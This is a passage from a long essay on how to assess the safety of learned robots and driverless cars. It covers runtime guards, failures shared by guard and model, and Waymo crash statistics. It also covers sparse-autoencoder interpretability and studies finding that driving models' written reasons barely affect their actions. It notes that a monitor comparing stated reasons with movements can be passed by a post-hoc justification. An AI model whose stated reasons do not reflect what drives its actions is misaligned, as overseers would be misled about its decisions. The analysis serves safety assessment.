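or once in 114 years of continuous operation. The same multiplication is popular in information security, where *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it is valid only if the layers of defence fail independently.

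Now suppose a tenth of the unsafe proposals come from a perception failure that the guard shares. The network doesn't see the worker, and neither does the guard, so it misses all of these. For the rest it is as good as before:

$$10^{-3} \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 10^{-3}) \approx 10^{-4} \text{ per hour}$$

That is about once every 14 months, or 100 times as often. Improving the guard's rules hardly helps, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared failures. Even a guard that caught every independent failure would leave the rate at 10⁻⁴. To get back to roughly 10⁻⁶, the developer would have to cut the shared fraction from a tenth to about a thousandth.

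It would also be hard to show that shared failures are rare. To be 95% confident that at most one unsafe proposal in 1,000 comes from a shared failure, a developer would need to observe around 3,000 unsafe proposals, none of them from a shared failure. At one unsafe proposal per 1,000 hours, that would take about 340 years. The developer could provoke unsafe proposals in simulation, but then the result would depend on which failures the team thought to simulate. To estimate the shared fraction, an assessor would therefore have to find out how the network fails, which the guard was supposed to make unnecessary.

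### Separate sensors

The obvious reply is to give the guard its own sensors. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, built a guard with a lidar detector that uses geometry and no machine learning. It doesn't classify anything and only establishes whether something is there. The detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of $k = 0.05$ and $b = 0.2$ m, the guarantee covers a kneeling worker 1 m tall from up to 16 m away, but somebody lying on the floor, 0.3 m high, only from 2 m. The inequality also yields a maximum safe speed. With the brakes and reaction time from the buffer zone example, a rover that has to stop within 2 m can drive at about 1.8 m/s. No image classifier comes with a guarantee like this.

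In the 2026 paper, the team tested the design in a simulator. They placed an obstacle in the car's lane and replayed commands from an empty road, as if the learned driver had missed the obstacle. The car hit the obstacle in all 10 runs without the guard and in none with it. But the proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are standing still or moving away, and workers in a waste store sometimes walk towards the rover.

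Real sensors can also fall short of the guarantee. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart with a lidar monitor for objects in the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the lidar sometimes missed an obstacle there or misjudged its distance. According to the logs, the cart should have braked much earlier than it did. To continue the tests, the team moved the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it. The cramped laboratory may have made the problem worse than it would be on a road, but the team's simulations had not revealed it.

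Separate sensors make shared failures less likely but do not rule them out. Thick dust in an aisle can interfere with a camera and a lidar at the same time, and two guards with identical software can have the same bug. *GURU* reports that the main concern about simultaneous failures in nuclear plants with digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. A developer who can show that the guard uses a different sensor, method and computer from the model has a much better case than one whose guard uses the model's own detections.

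Another partial remedy is for perception components to report "unknown" instead of passing on a doubtful statement, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends. The guard could then slow the rover. This works when the network's confidence drops, but not when the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Robots that can't simply stop

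All of this assumes that the guard has a safe action to switch to. Bansal and colleagues explicitly assume that the car starts in a state where a safe action exists and that each safe action leads to another such state. A slow rover usually meets this condition because it can stand still, but a drone with a failing battery can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in the wrong place may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. In one of the tests by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, the model planned a route into the oncoming lane, and the guard stopped the car because no permitted command remained. The benchmark recorded a timeout, but on a real road, another vehicle might have hit the car if it was already in that lane.

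The fallback can do more than stop the robot. The simple controller in an aircraft can keep it flying, and a drone's guard could include an emergency landing routine. But then the guard has to choose where to land, just as the rover's guard would have to choose between halting and driving back to the entrance. Fisher and colleagues want people to be able to examine exactly this kind of decision. Containment therefore still requires transparent high-level decisions, but it moves some of them into the guard, which people can at least read.

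### Guards that intervene too often

A monitor that always applied the brakes would pass every safety test. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that an overly conservative monitor can make the car freeze, while an overly permissive one is only a weak filter. Frequent emergency braking can also cause rear-end collisions.

The lidar guard from *Perception Simplex* can prevent a car from finishing its route by stopping it for harmless obstacles. When the simulated obstacle stood in the neighbouring lane, where it was no threat, the unguarded car finished all 10 runs. The guarded car finished one, because the guard couldn't detect which lane the obstacle was in and kept making emergency stops. *Synergistic Simplex* let the guard use the learned model's lane detection, so that it only released the throttle for an obstacle in the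 next lane. The car then finished seven of 10 runs.

They argue that this is safe because lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, which they define as neither function feeding into the other. But both outputs come from the same trained model and the same sensor data, so something that causes an error in detecting the obstacle might also cause one in detecting the lane. The team assumes that lane detection is correct because errors in it are dangerous with or without the guard. That is true, but the assumption makes the better performance depend partly on an opaque component again.

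A second improvement avoids this problem. The guard sends the planner the obstacle's location and requests a new plan, which it then checks, instead of overriding the planner at once. In a separate simulation with an obstacle in the car's own lane, the car completed 29 of 39 routes this way. TransFuser++, the end-to-end model in the main experiments, was not tested in this simulation because it cannot accept such constraints.

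The golf cart had a simpler fault. A single brake signal made it stop completely, and it sometimes received one when an object was a safe distance away. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that it react only after several consecutive signals. This reduces false alarms but delays real stops. If the rover's guard waited for five signals a tenth of a second apart, the rover would travel another 0.8 m at full speed, and the buffer zone would have to grow from 2.4 m to 3.2 m. In a narrow aisle, a buffer zone that size could take up most of the rover's space.

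Developers usually have to find such settings by testing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends tests close to the safety limit to determine when the guard should step in, but states that the resulting thresholds are not formal guarantees. Even fully verified switching logic can switch at the wrong moment. Guan and colleagues want developers to report what triggers the guard, how often it intervenes and how much it reduces the robot's progress. An assessor should ask for the same information, because interventions every few minutes are also evidence that the guarded component is poor.

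### Mistakes that no limit forbids

A robot can fail at some tasks, such as closing a box or tucking in a chair, without breaking any speed or distance limit. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a dissertation on robot arms, develops monitors for these tasks that check for erratic behaviour and a lack of progress. They judge progress with a large trained model that interprets images and text. This may work well, but such a monitor is no longer simpler and easier to analyse than the component it checks.

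The waste-store rover has a similar problem when its classifier misses a cut in a drum. Driving on to the next waypoint breaks no limit, so the guard correctly lets the command through. A guard could catch the mistake only if it could recognise cuts itself. Without such a guard, the assessor has to rely on how many cuts the classifier missed in tests.

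## The view that measured performance is enough

Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck resort to counting mistakes only for components whose workings nobody can read. Others would assess the whole robot this way, by measuring how often it hurts someone and comparing that with the alternatives. They see no need to examine its reasoning.

Driving examiners already judge learners by how they drive. They watch a learner for less than an hour and never find out how the learner's brain gets from seeing a red light to pressing the brake. After the test, drivers keep or lose their licences based on what they do on the road. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

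The philosopher Alex John London uses medical examples of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that doctors' knowledge of causes is often incomplete and uncertain, so explaining how a system gets its results can matter less than testing whether they are accurate. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a similar view in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They think people can be justified in believing an opaque system's results if there is good evidence that the system is reliable.

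Requiring readable decisions in a safety-critical robot can also mean accepting more injuries. If an opaque robot injures one person in 100,000 hours of work and the best readable one injures three, a regulator who insists on readable decisions accepts two extra injuries per 100,000 hours in return for being able to read the rules. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, cites a RAND study of a similar trade-off for self-driving cars. In its model, releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued in a press statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge self-driving cars by consistent data from millions of miles, not by a single incident or viral video.

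The philosophers qualify this view. London wants regulators to restrict each system to tasks on which its accuracy has been tested. Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability is necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor in acting on a system's results. Neither paper supports deploying a robot in a new store because it performed well in another.

### Why a driving test works for people

Fisher and colleagues reply to the comparison with human licensing that a driving test assumes the learner has common sense and an instinct for self-preservation, which software lacks. An examiner doesn't have to check whether a learner would drive into a sofa lying in the road, because people know to avoid it without being taught. With a robot, the examiner would have to test for that and for everything else that no sensible person would do.

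This is a good reason not to license a robot after a short test, but it is a much weaker objection to relying on a long record. If a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles among people, the record already includes whatever harm its lack of common sense has caused. If the cars have met plenty of sofas, nobody has to assume how they will handle one.

### How much a clean record proves

The difficulty is the length of the record. Suppose a robot fails on each trial with probability $p$, and the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this to 5%:

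$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$ when $p$ is small. So after $n$ trials without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. For 100 such trials, this gives a bound of 3%, and the exact bound is 2.95%. The formula also works if $n$ counts miles or hours instead of trials.

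Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock did this calculation for cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road fatality rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, their operator would need

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. One death on the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74.

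Showing that a robot fails less than once in a million hours takes three million hours of operation without a failure. One robot running continuously would take 342 years to reach that total, while a thousand robots would take about four months. Much of the disagreement about whether measured performance is enough arises because some people have a single robot in mind and others a large fleet.

### A record of 271 million miles

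Waymo is in the second situation. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. These are the main results:

| Crashes in which | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| somebody was seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
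| an airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| somebody was injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

(The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat the human figures as exact and the number of Waymo crashes as random, so they cover chance and nothing else.)

The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of total mileage in the same areas. Waymo's researchers kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo's cars use, which excludes freeways. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where those cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. For both humans and the fleet, they counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A typical crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes for humans but vehicles for the fleet would have made the fleet look almost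 twice as bad as it was.

Some of these choices affect the result a lot. People don't report every crash, so the researchers assumed that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from police records and raised the human figure to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, which is still large. The human figures also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the comparison tests whether the fleet is safer than current traffic. A careful driver would be a tougher standard. In a post on the latest figures, Waymo calls the data "unequivocal". That is too strong for a comparison that depends on so many adjustments, although none of them explains nearly all of the difference.

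Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the data, and its researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies had to file between 2021 and 2024, and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 of these, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Allowing for chance in the same way as above, the reduction is between 60% and 76%. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

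The results for individual cities differ more. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo's own figure is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures measure different outcomes in different periods, and Waymo's benchmark is weighted towards the more dangerous parts of the city. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers. But Collision Repair Mag reports that this result is based on about 555,000 miles, in which human drivers would have had two or three crashes at the average rate for the four cities. A difference of one crash would therefore have changed the result substantially.

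Another possible bias is that many driverless cars are empty when they crash, so fewer people can be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined a sample of crashes from several companies and found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. Among driverless crashes with a passenger in the car, the figure was 44%. Empty cars thus explain about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This makes it unlikely that empty cars account for most of the improvement.

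Insurance claims also support the safety record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so older cars don't fully explain the difference.

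All this is strong evidence that these cars cause less harm than human drivers in the places where they operate. But without a comparison to driverless cars whose decisions were written out as rules, it isn't evidence that opaque decisions are safer than readable ones. Nobody can tell from these figures whether a transparency requirement would have made the cars any worse.

### What the counts leave out

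An outcome-based regulator also needs companies to be open, but about different things, such as crashes and mileage. US companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS therefore could not establish how often the other companies' vehicles crash. It also doubts that the federal reporting system is good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Another problem is that companies write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang used a language model to classify, from these descriptions, whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. Among 512 crashes for which the company had named a police agency elsewhere in the form, the model classified 46% as not reportable because the description never mentioned the police. Towing records are also a misleading guide to damage. Only the company's car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the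 other vehicle in 159, because operators collect any car that can't resume driving by itself, however slight the damage.

Crash counts can still show where a fleet is weak. Waymo's cars had only 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, at 48% (88 compared with about 169), and these now make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes. Usually the other driver runs into the Waymo car. According to Smart Cities Dive, IIHS found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

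One explanation would be that the cars brake abruptly and surprise the people behind them. Jang raises this possibility and finds no sign of it in his data on how the cars were moving at impact. But if an assessor suspected that the cars sometimes brake for hazards that don't exist, the crash count wouldn't help, because it would be the same whether a car had braked for a child or for a shadow. The assessor would need to know what the car had detected and why it braked, which is the kind of information that Fisher and colleagues want robots to provide.

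### Deaths, new cities and new software

Waymo's fleet has driven almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but this doesn't settle whether it kills fewer people than human drivers do. The calculation requires a record without any deaths, and at the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in that distance, too few for a useful comparison. Waymo accepts this and doesn't publish a separate result for fatal crashes. It also has too few freeway miles for a comparison on freeways.

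These gaps may close quickly. At the end of March 2026, Waymo had reported 220.6 million miles, about 51 million more than three months earlier. At that rate, the fleet would take about 16 months to drive RAND's 275 million miles, but its software may change during that time.

Most of the published results combine all the software versions since the service began. Strictly speaking, they describe the average of those versions, weighted by mileage, and not the one on the road today. Waymo points out that the recent versions count for most because the fleet drives much more than it used to. It is also possible to look at one quarter separately by subtracting the March figures from the June figures:

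- The fleet had about 27 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 160. That is a reduction of 83%, and chance can't explain it.
- It had no additional crashes with serious injuries, where human drivers would have had seven or eight. By the same reasoning as before, the true number could be as high as three, so the reduction is at least 60%.
- At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about half a death. Even a quarter without any deaths couldn't rule out that the cars were five times as deadly as human drivers.

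These figures are approximate because Waymo may have revised some older cases between the two editions. The operator of a large fleet can therefore check how often a new software version is involved in injuries within months, but it can't do the same for deaths unless the fleet drives far more or the software changes far less often.

How much of the old record carries over depends on how likely the update is to make things worse. Suppose years of work have shown that a robot fails less than once in a million hours. Now the developer sends out an update, and there is a 1% chance that it contains a defect that causes a failure every 1,000 hours. The expected failure rate from this defect alone is

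$$0.01 \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-5} \text{ per hour,}$$

or ten times the limit that the old record had established. The numbers are invented, but the developer would need to know the real ones. To show from experience alone that fewer than 1% of updates contain such a defect, they would need about 300 updates without one, because $3/300$ is 1%. With one update a week, that takes almost six years.

A fleet of 1,000 cars would probably run into this defect within hours, and the operator could withdraw the update. But all the cars would have the defect at the same time, whereas human drivers don't all develop the same dangerous habit overnight.

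A new city raises the same question. In Waymo's five areas, human drivers have between 1.95 and 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's fleet has between 0.52 and 0.86. This narrower range suggests that the fleet's record carries over fairly well from one of these areas to another. But none of them gets much snow, so the record is little evidence of how the cars would perform in a snowstorm. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to start driverless operation in Denver, where it snows every winter, and to move its software to a new type of car.

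Even Waymo, the company with the best outcome data, doesn't treat outcomes as sufficient. A new version has no record on the road before its release. The company says that its safety case settles whether a version is "safe enough" to release, and that the crash statistics serve as a check afterwards.

### One robot in one store

The waste-store rover's operating record can establish much less. If the rover works 2,000 hours a year for ten years and never injures anyone, it will have 20,000 hours without a failure. The formula then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of one in about 6,700 hours, or one every three years and four months. If operators around the world bought 100 identical rovers and shared their data, they would need 15 years to reach three million hours, and they could not change the software during that time.

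The hours aren't independent trials either. A rover that visits the same 12 waypoints every day mostly repeats the same situations, so ten years in an empty aisle provide hardly any evidence about what happens when a worker kneels in it. Simulation can add as many hours as the developer can pay for, but the resulting limit applies only to the simulated store and its simulated workers.

Some of the rover's failures may also go unnoticed. A car crash is hard to miss, but when the rover drives past a cut drum without reporting it, nothing happens at first. If nobody inspects the drum again, the mistake is never recorded, so a rover that overlooks most of the damage could have a perfect record. To find these mistakes, the operator would have to send people or another instrument to check a sample of the drums, although the rover was bought partly to keep people out of the store.

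For a robot like this, other evidence has to do most of the work, and it can make a short record more useful. Suppose that proofs, reviews and tests have left an assessor 90% confident that the rover's software has no dangerous defect, and that any such defect would cause a failure about every 1,000 hours. After 3,000 clean hours, the probability of a defect falls from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1 \times e^{-3}}{0.9 + 0.1 \times e^{-3}} \approx 0.55\%$$

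That takes 18 months at 2,000 hours a year. But if the defect would cause a failure only once every 100,000 hours, the same record lowers its probability only from 10% to 9.7%. The initial 90% is also a judgement that nobody can measure. It would be easier to defend for a verified decision layer than for a network that has only passed tests.

Engineers who build learning robots also seem to want a mixture of evidence. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a panel at the SAE World Congress, an automotive engineering conference. Panelists with a background in machine learning stressed that good scores alone don't show that a model is ready for use, because it may still fail in rare situations or when a sensor deteriorates. The panel recommended combining scenario tests, simulation and operating data with monitors, fallbacks and clear limits on where the machine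 may work. The paper also calls on policymakers to require a transparent order of priorities for cases in which safety conflicts with traffic rules, such as crossing a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. Regulators can't infer those priorities from a crash rate, even one measured over 271 million miles.

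## The view that learned control can be inspected after training

If the waste-store rover has a BDI agent, an assessor can read the agent's plans to find out when the rover puts a worker's safety before its inspection round. An end-to-end policy lacks the separate decision layer that Fisher and colleagues want people to examine, so it has no plans for the assessor to read.

Some researchers reply that people can recover the reasons for a network's decisions after training. They search the network for concepts, train it to explain its decisions in words, or make it output intermediate results such as detected objects and planned routes. How much these methods help depends on what the assessor needs. An explanation of one case may be enough, such as why the rover turned back on Tuesday. A causal claim about a class of cases is more useful, such as that high radiation readings make the rover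 turn back. A guarantee for all cases is the most demanding, like the one AJPF provides for an agent's choices in every situation that the model covers.

### Why developers give up the decision layer

When separate components pass information along, some of it gets lost. A perception component might report "person ahead" and leave out that the person has seen the rover and is stepping aside. Guan and colleagues describe end-to-end driving as a response to this problem. Developers of separate components also tend to improve each one by its own measure, so a detector can improve without the car driving any better. In an end-to-end model, training adjusts all the parts towards good trajectories.

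Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, add that nobody can write rules for every situation a car will meet. Fisher concludes from the same observation that assessors must examine how the robot chooses, while developers of end-to-end policies conclude that the robot should learn from examples how to choose.

In real cars, developers often combine learning with conventional software. According to Hu and colleagues, they mostly use learning to choose the manoeuvre or the path, and keep more predictable methods underneath as a safety layer. Fisher and colleagues want nearly the opposite division, in which the high-level choices are readable.

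Many of the newest policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models. Developers start with a model that already handles text and images and train it to output movements as well. People can then give the robot instructions in ordinary language, and the model may work better in unusual scenes because it has learned about many things that rarely appear in driving data.

Wayve is already deploying end-to-end policies on public streets, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026). It is hard to tell how many other vehicles use them, because companies can run learned planners without publishing how they work. The evidence for robots that handle objects comes mainly from experiments. In March 2026, Agia still treated the use of learned policies in everyday human spaces as a future possibility.

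### Concepts inside the network

A single unit in a neural network rarely represents a single concept. Suppose one unit responds to people and drums, and another responds to drums and shadows. If only the first responds, the camera is probably showing a person; if only the second responds, a shadow; and if both respond, a drum. The two units together encode three concepts, but nobody could discover this by studying either unit alone.

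Researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, to undo this mixing. It takes the list of numbers $x$ from one layer of the trained policy and approximates it as a sum of fixed patterns:

$$x \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

Each pattern $d_i$ is a candidate concept, and $z_i$ measures how strongly it is present. Only a limited number of the $z_i$ may be nonzero at once. In the example, the patterns would be (1, 0) for a person, (1, 1) for a drum and (0, 1) for a shadow. When both units respond, the simplest solution is one drum. This will usually be right, but a person next to a shadow would produce the same numbers.

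The patterns have no labels, so researchers interpret each one by looking for what the scenes in which it is strongest have in common. They can then change a pattern's strength, $z_i$, feed the result back into the policy and see whether the planned movement changes. This test makes causal claims possible, and a heat map doesn't include it.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied the method to two driving models, GTRS and iPad. GTRS considers many candidate trajectories, predicts how each would score for progress, collisions, traffic lights and so on, and selects the best. They inserted an autoencoder with 256 patterns just before this scoring step. One pattern had a negative influence on several scores, and two others were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero and evaluated the model on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recordings of real traffic:

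| Score (1 is best) | With autoencoder | Three patterns switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Avoiding collisions that are the car's fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

GTRS scored 0.524 overall without any autoencoder, so the edited model also beat the original, though it drove more cautiously and made less progress. But inserting an autoencoder changes the overall score even when no patterns are switched off. A larger autoencoder with 1,024 patterns raised it to 0.552, and one with 128 patterns lowered it to 0.418. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report the effect of switching off three random patterns, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from which patterns were chosen. Other vehicles in NAVSIM don't react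 to the car, so the test can't show how the cautious version would perform in live traffic.

An assessor would learn more from what the two models respond to. In GTRS, patterns for "car ahead" influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the training data, in which a car close in front often means a junction or a red light. A model that relies on this connection could do well in most tests and still misjudge a red light on an empty road. In iPad, removing the rear camera's images changed none of the patterns, so the model apparently didn't use that camera. This would be a serious problem for a safety case that relied on the car detecting what is behind it.

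Gagvani and colleagues studied their own planner, which uses a single front camera, the route command (straight, left or right) and the car's movements over the last four seconds. The patterns fell into four groups, from which the team could recover the route command with 98.3% accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds because the command was one of the model's inputs, so the model had to contain it in some form. The accuracy figures for each command also imply that the car was going straight in roughly 78–89% of the scenes, so always guessing "straight" would have been right most of the time.

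The team's image edits are more informative. In one scene they turned a green light red and changed nothing else. A few patterns shifted strongly, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. They then manually turned up the patterns that react to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians to test whether these also affect braking. The effect went in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the two effects was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some patterns that respond to an image don't have a clear matching effect on braking.

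The team also measured what makes the patterns vary. The route command and the car's recent movements accounted for 67% of the variation, the image alone for 14%, and combinations of the image with the other two for nearly all the rest. These shares depend on which commands and movements the team chose to combine, but they would still give an assessor a reason to test whether the car makes enough use of the image of the road. The planner never had to drive the paths it produced, so the study can't show how an intervention would affect a whole journey.

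A concept search might find a pattern in a trained network that plays the same role as a BDI agent's belief that the radiation is high. If the rover stopped turning back whenever engineers switched that pattern off, the assessor would have good evidence, but not a guarantee, that the pattern causes the rover to turn back in situations like the ones tested. The autoencoder only approximates the layer, and Motzkus and Bernhard consider it generally infeasible to give every pattern a clear meaning. A guarantee would also require proof that the pattern is active whenever it should be. For anything the rover recognises by camera, that proof would need a definition that engineers lack, which is the same reason they cannot verify an image classifier.

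Agia looks for the origin of a robot's behaviour in its training data, using influence functions, which estimate how the robot's results would change if a particular demonstration had counted for more or less in training. Developers can use these estimates to find the demonstrations behind a failure. If a robot arm drops things because one demonstrator had a sloppy grip, developers can remove that person's examples and retrain the robot. This helps with repairs, but it doesn't tell an assessor when a fault will appear.

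### Reasons in words

Some VLA models generate a sentence such as "a worker is kneeling ahead, so I will stop" before they output a movement. If the sentence determined the movement, a supervisor could read the rover's reasons as it drove. The process has three steps:

1. The model receives a context $x$, which contains the camera images, the robot's recent movements and any instructions.
2. It generates a text $c$ based on $x$.
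3. It generates a trajectory $a$ based on both $x$ and $c$.

$$c \sim p(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid x, c)$$

The second formula does not require the trajectory to depend on the text, because the images are still part of $x$ and the model can calculate a trajectory from them without using the text. The connection between text and trajectory also depends on the model's design. AutoVLA generates the trajectory as a continuation of the text. In the Alpamayo models, a separate network produces the trajectory from the language model's internal state. ORION's planner receives an internal summary instead of the text itself.

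Generating long texts takes too much time in real traffic, which gives developers a reason to weaken the link between the text and the driving decision further. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, describes designs that produce the text and the trajectory in parallel from the same visual features. Learning to generate reasons may have improved such a model's driving, but the text it generates for a particular scene doesn't have to affect its decision.

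The texts used in training are also a problem. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes how one team produces them. From a recorded drive, the team extracts what the car did from three seconds before a given moment to six seconds after it. Several vision-language models then receive the scene and the manoeuvre and suggest reasons, and the reason with the most agreement is kept. Nobody asks the driver, so if the driver slowed down because a phone rang, the models would presumably still find something in the scene to explain it. A VLA model trained on such texts learns to produce plausible justifications, which may not match what determines its own movements.

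Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested AutoVLA, ORION and two Alpamayo models by editing their reasons before they generated a trajectory. For example, the team turned a decision to stop for a pedestrian into a statement that the path was clear. They also inserted reasons from other scenes, replaced the text with meaningless dots, or deleted it. Since a model might react to any new wording, they measured how far the trajectory moved when the meaning changed and subtracted how far it moved after a mere paraphrase:

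$$\Delta = d_{\text{changed meaning}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Changing the meaning had little effect compared with blanking the camera images. In a reverse test, the team erased the object that a model had named as its reason from the images and let the model generate a new text and trajectory. They did this for 425 objects in total across three of the models. From both tests, they conclude that the reasons are only weakly connected to the driving.

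Blanking the cameras is a demanding comparison, because a stated reason could affect the driving a lot and still matter less than the camera images. A model can also be right to ignore a false sentence. If the text describes a clear road but the camera shows a pedestrian, the car should brake. But if the car brakes regardless of the text, nobody can use the text to explain why it braked.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports more favourable results from the VLADriveBench study, which tested ORION and two Alpamayo models in the driving simulator CARLA. In that study, the text influenced Alpamayo 1.5's actions but not ORION's, which is unsurprising because ORION's planner never receives the text. Manalu and colleagues also tested Alpamayo 1.5, but the two findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because an effect can be real and still be small. An assessor would have to test the exact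 model that a developer wants to use, and test it again after retraining.

The models are also not very good at identifying causes. Suppose a car is approaching a green light while a pedestrian waits at the crossing and another car is parked at the roadside. The car keeps going because of the light. The pedestrian would matter if they stepped into the road, and the parked car doesn't matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such differences with 7,285 questions, most of them yes/no, written with the help of a language model. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. The ten driving models among them scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than general-purpose models that use the same language model.

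Chembu and colleagues also found no correlation between how well a model answered and how well it planned trajectories for changed scenes. With so few models, only a strong correlation would have stood out, so this finding carries little weight by itself. It is more worrying how the models responded when a question changed the scene, for instance by turning the light red. Most either overreacted or planned nearly the same path as before. (The researchers had to construct the "correct" paths themselves, because no recording can show what would have happened.)

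If the text doesn't reliably determine the action, developers can still check whether the two match. *Drive the Thoughts* is about monitoring this match while a car is driving, and it also describes a method by Wu and colleagues for robots that handle objects on a table. The robot generates several possible action sequences, a simulation predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model selects one whose outcome fits the written plan, so the plan helps determine the action. A monitor that only compares text and movement provides weaker evidence that the text influenced the action. A rover that writes "turning back because of the radiation" and then turns back would pass the check even if a shadow made it turn. An investigator should treat the stated reason as a lead and look for other evidence of the cause.

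### Objects and routes

An end-to-end model can also produce results that people can check before the robot moves. UniAD, an influential driving model, detects and tracks objects, draws a map and predicts how other road users will move. Its developers trained all these functions to support the final plan. Many newer models output a planned trajectory instead of steering commands, so software can compare the path with the road and the obstacles before the car follows it. Some developers use outputs such as detected objects only during training and then remove them, so an assessor needs to know which ones remain in the finished robot.

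These outputs are often the most useful evidence about a single case. If the rover hits a worker and the log lists no person among the detected objects, the investigator can start with object detection. If the log lists the worker, the accident is harder to explain. Unlike a BDI agent's beliefs, the list of objects may be a by-product of internal features from which the model also calculates the trajectory. The rover can then drive on even though the model has detected the worker correctly. Guan and colleagues warn that correct intermediate results don't guarantee a safe action.

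Engineers can find out whether a detected object affects the path by removing it from the internal features and planning again. As with the concepts, this could support a causal claim about the kinds of scene they test. They could also design the model so that the planner receives only the list. This would make the planner's inputs readable, but it would also bring back a hand-over point like the one between perception and the decision layer, and with it the loss of information that developers wanted to avoid. Guan and colleagues think the important question is where to put the interfaces that people need for safety and debugging, and that a model can keep such interfaces even if its developers train it end to end. A guard that checks the planned path can guarantee that the path stays within certain limits, but this guarantee comes from the guard and does not show why the model chose the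 path.

### A safety case for a car that takes instructions

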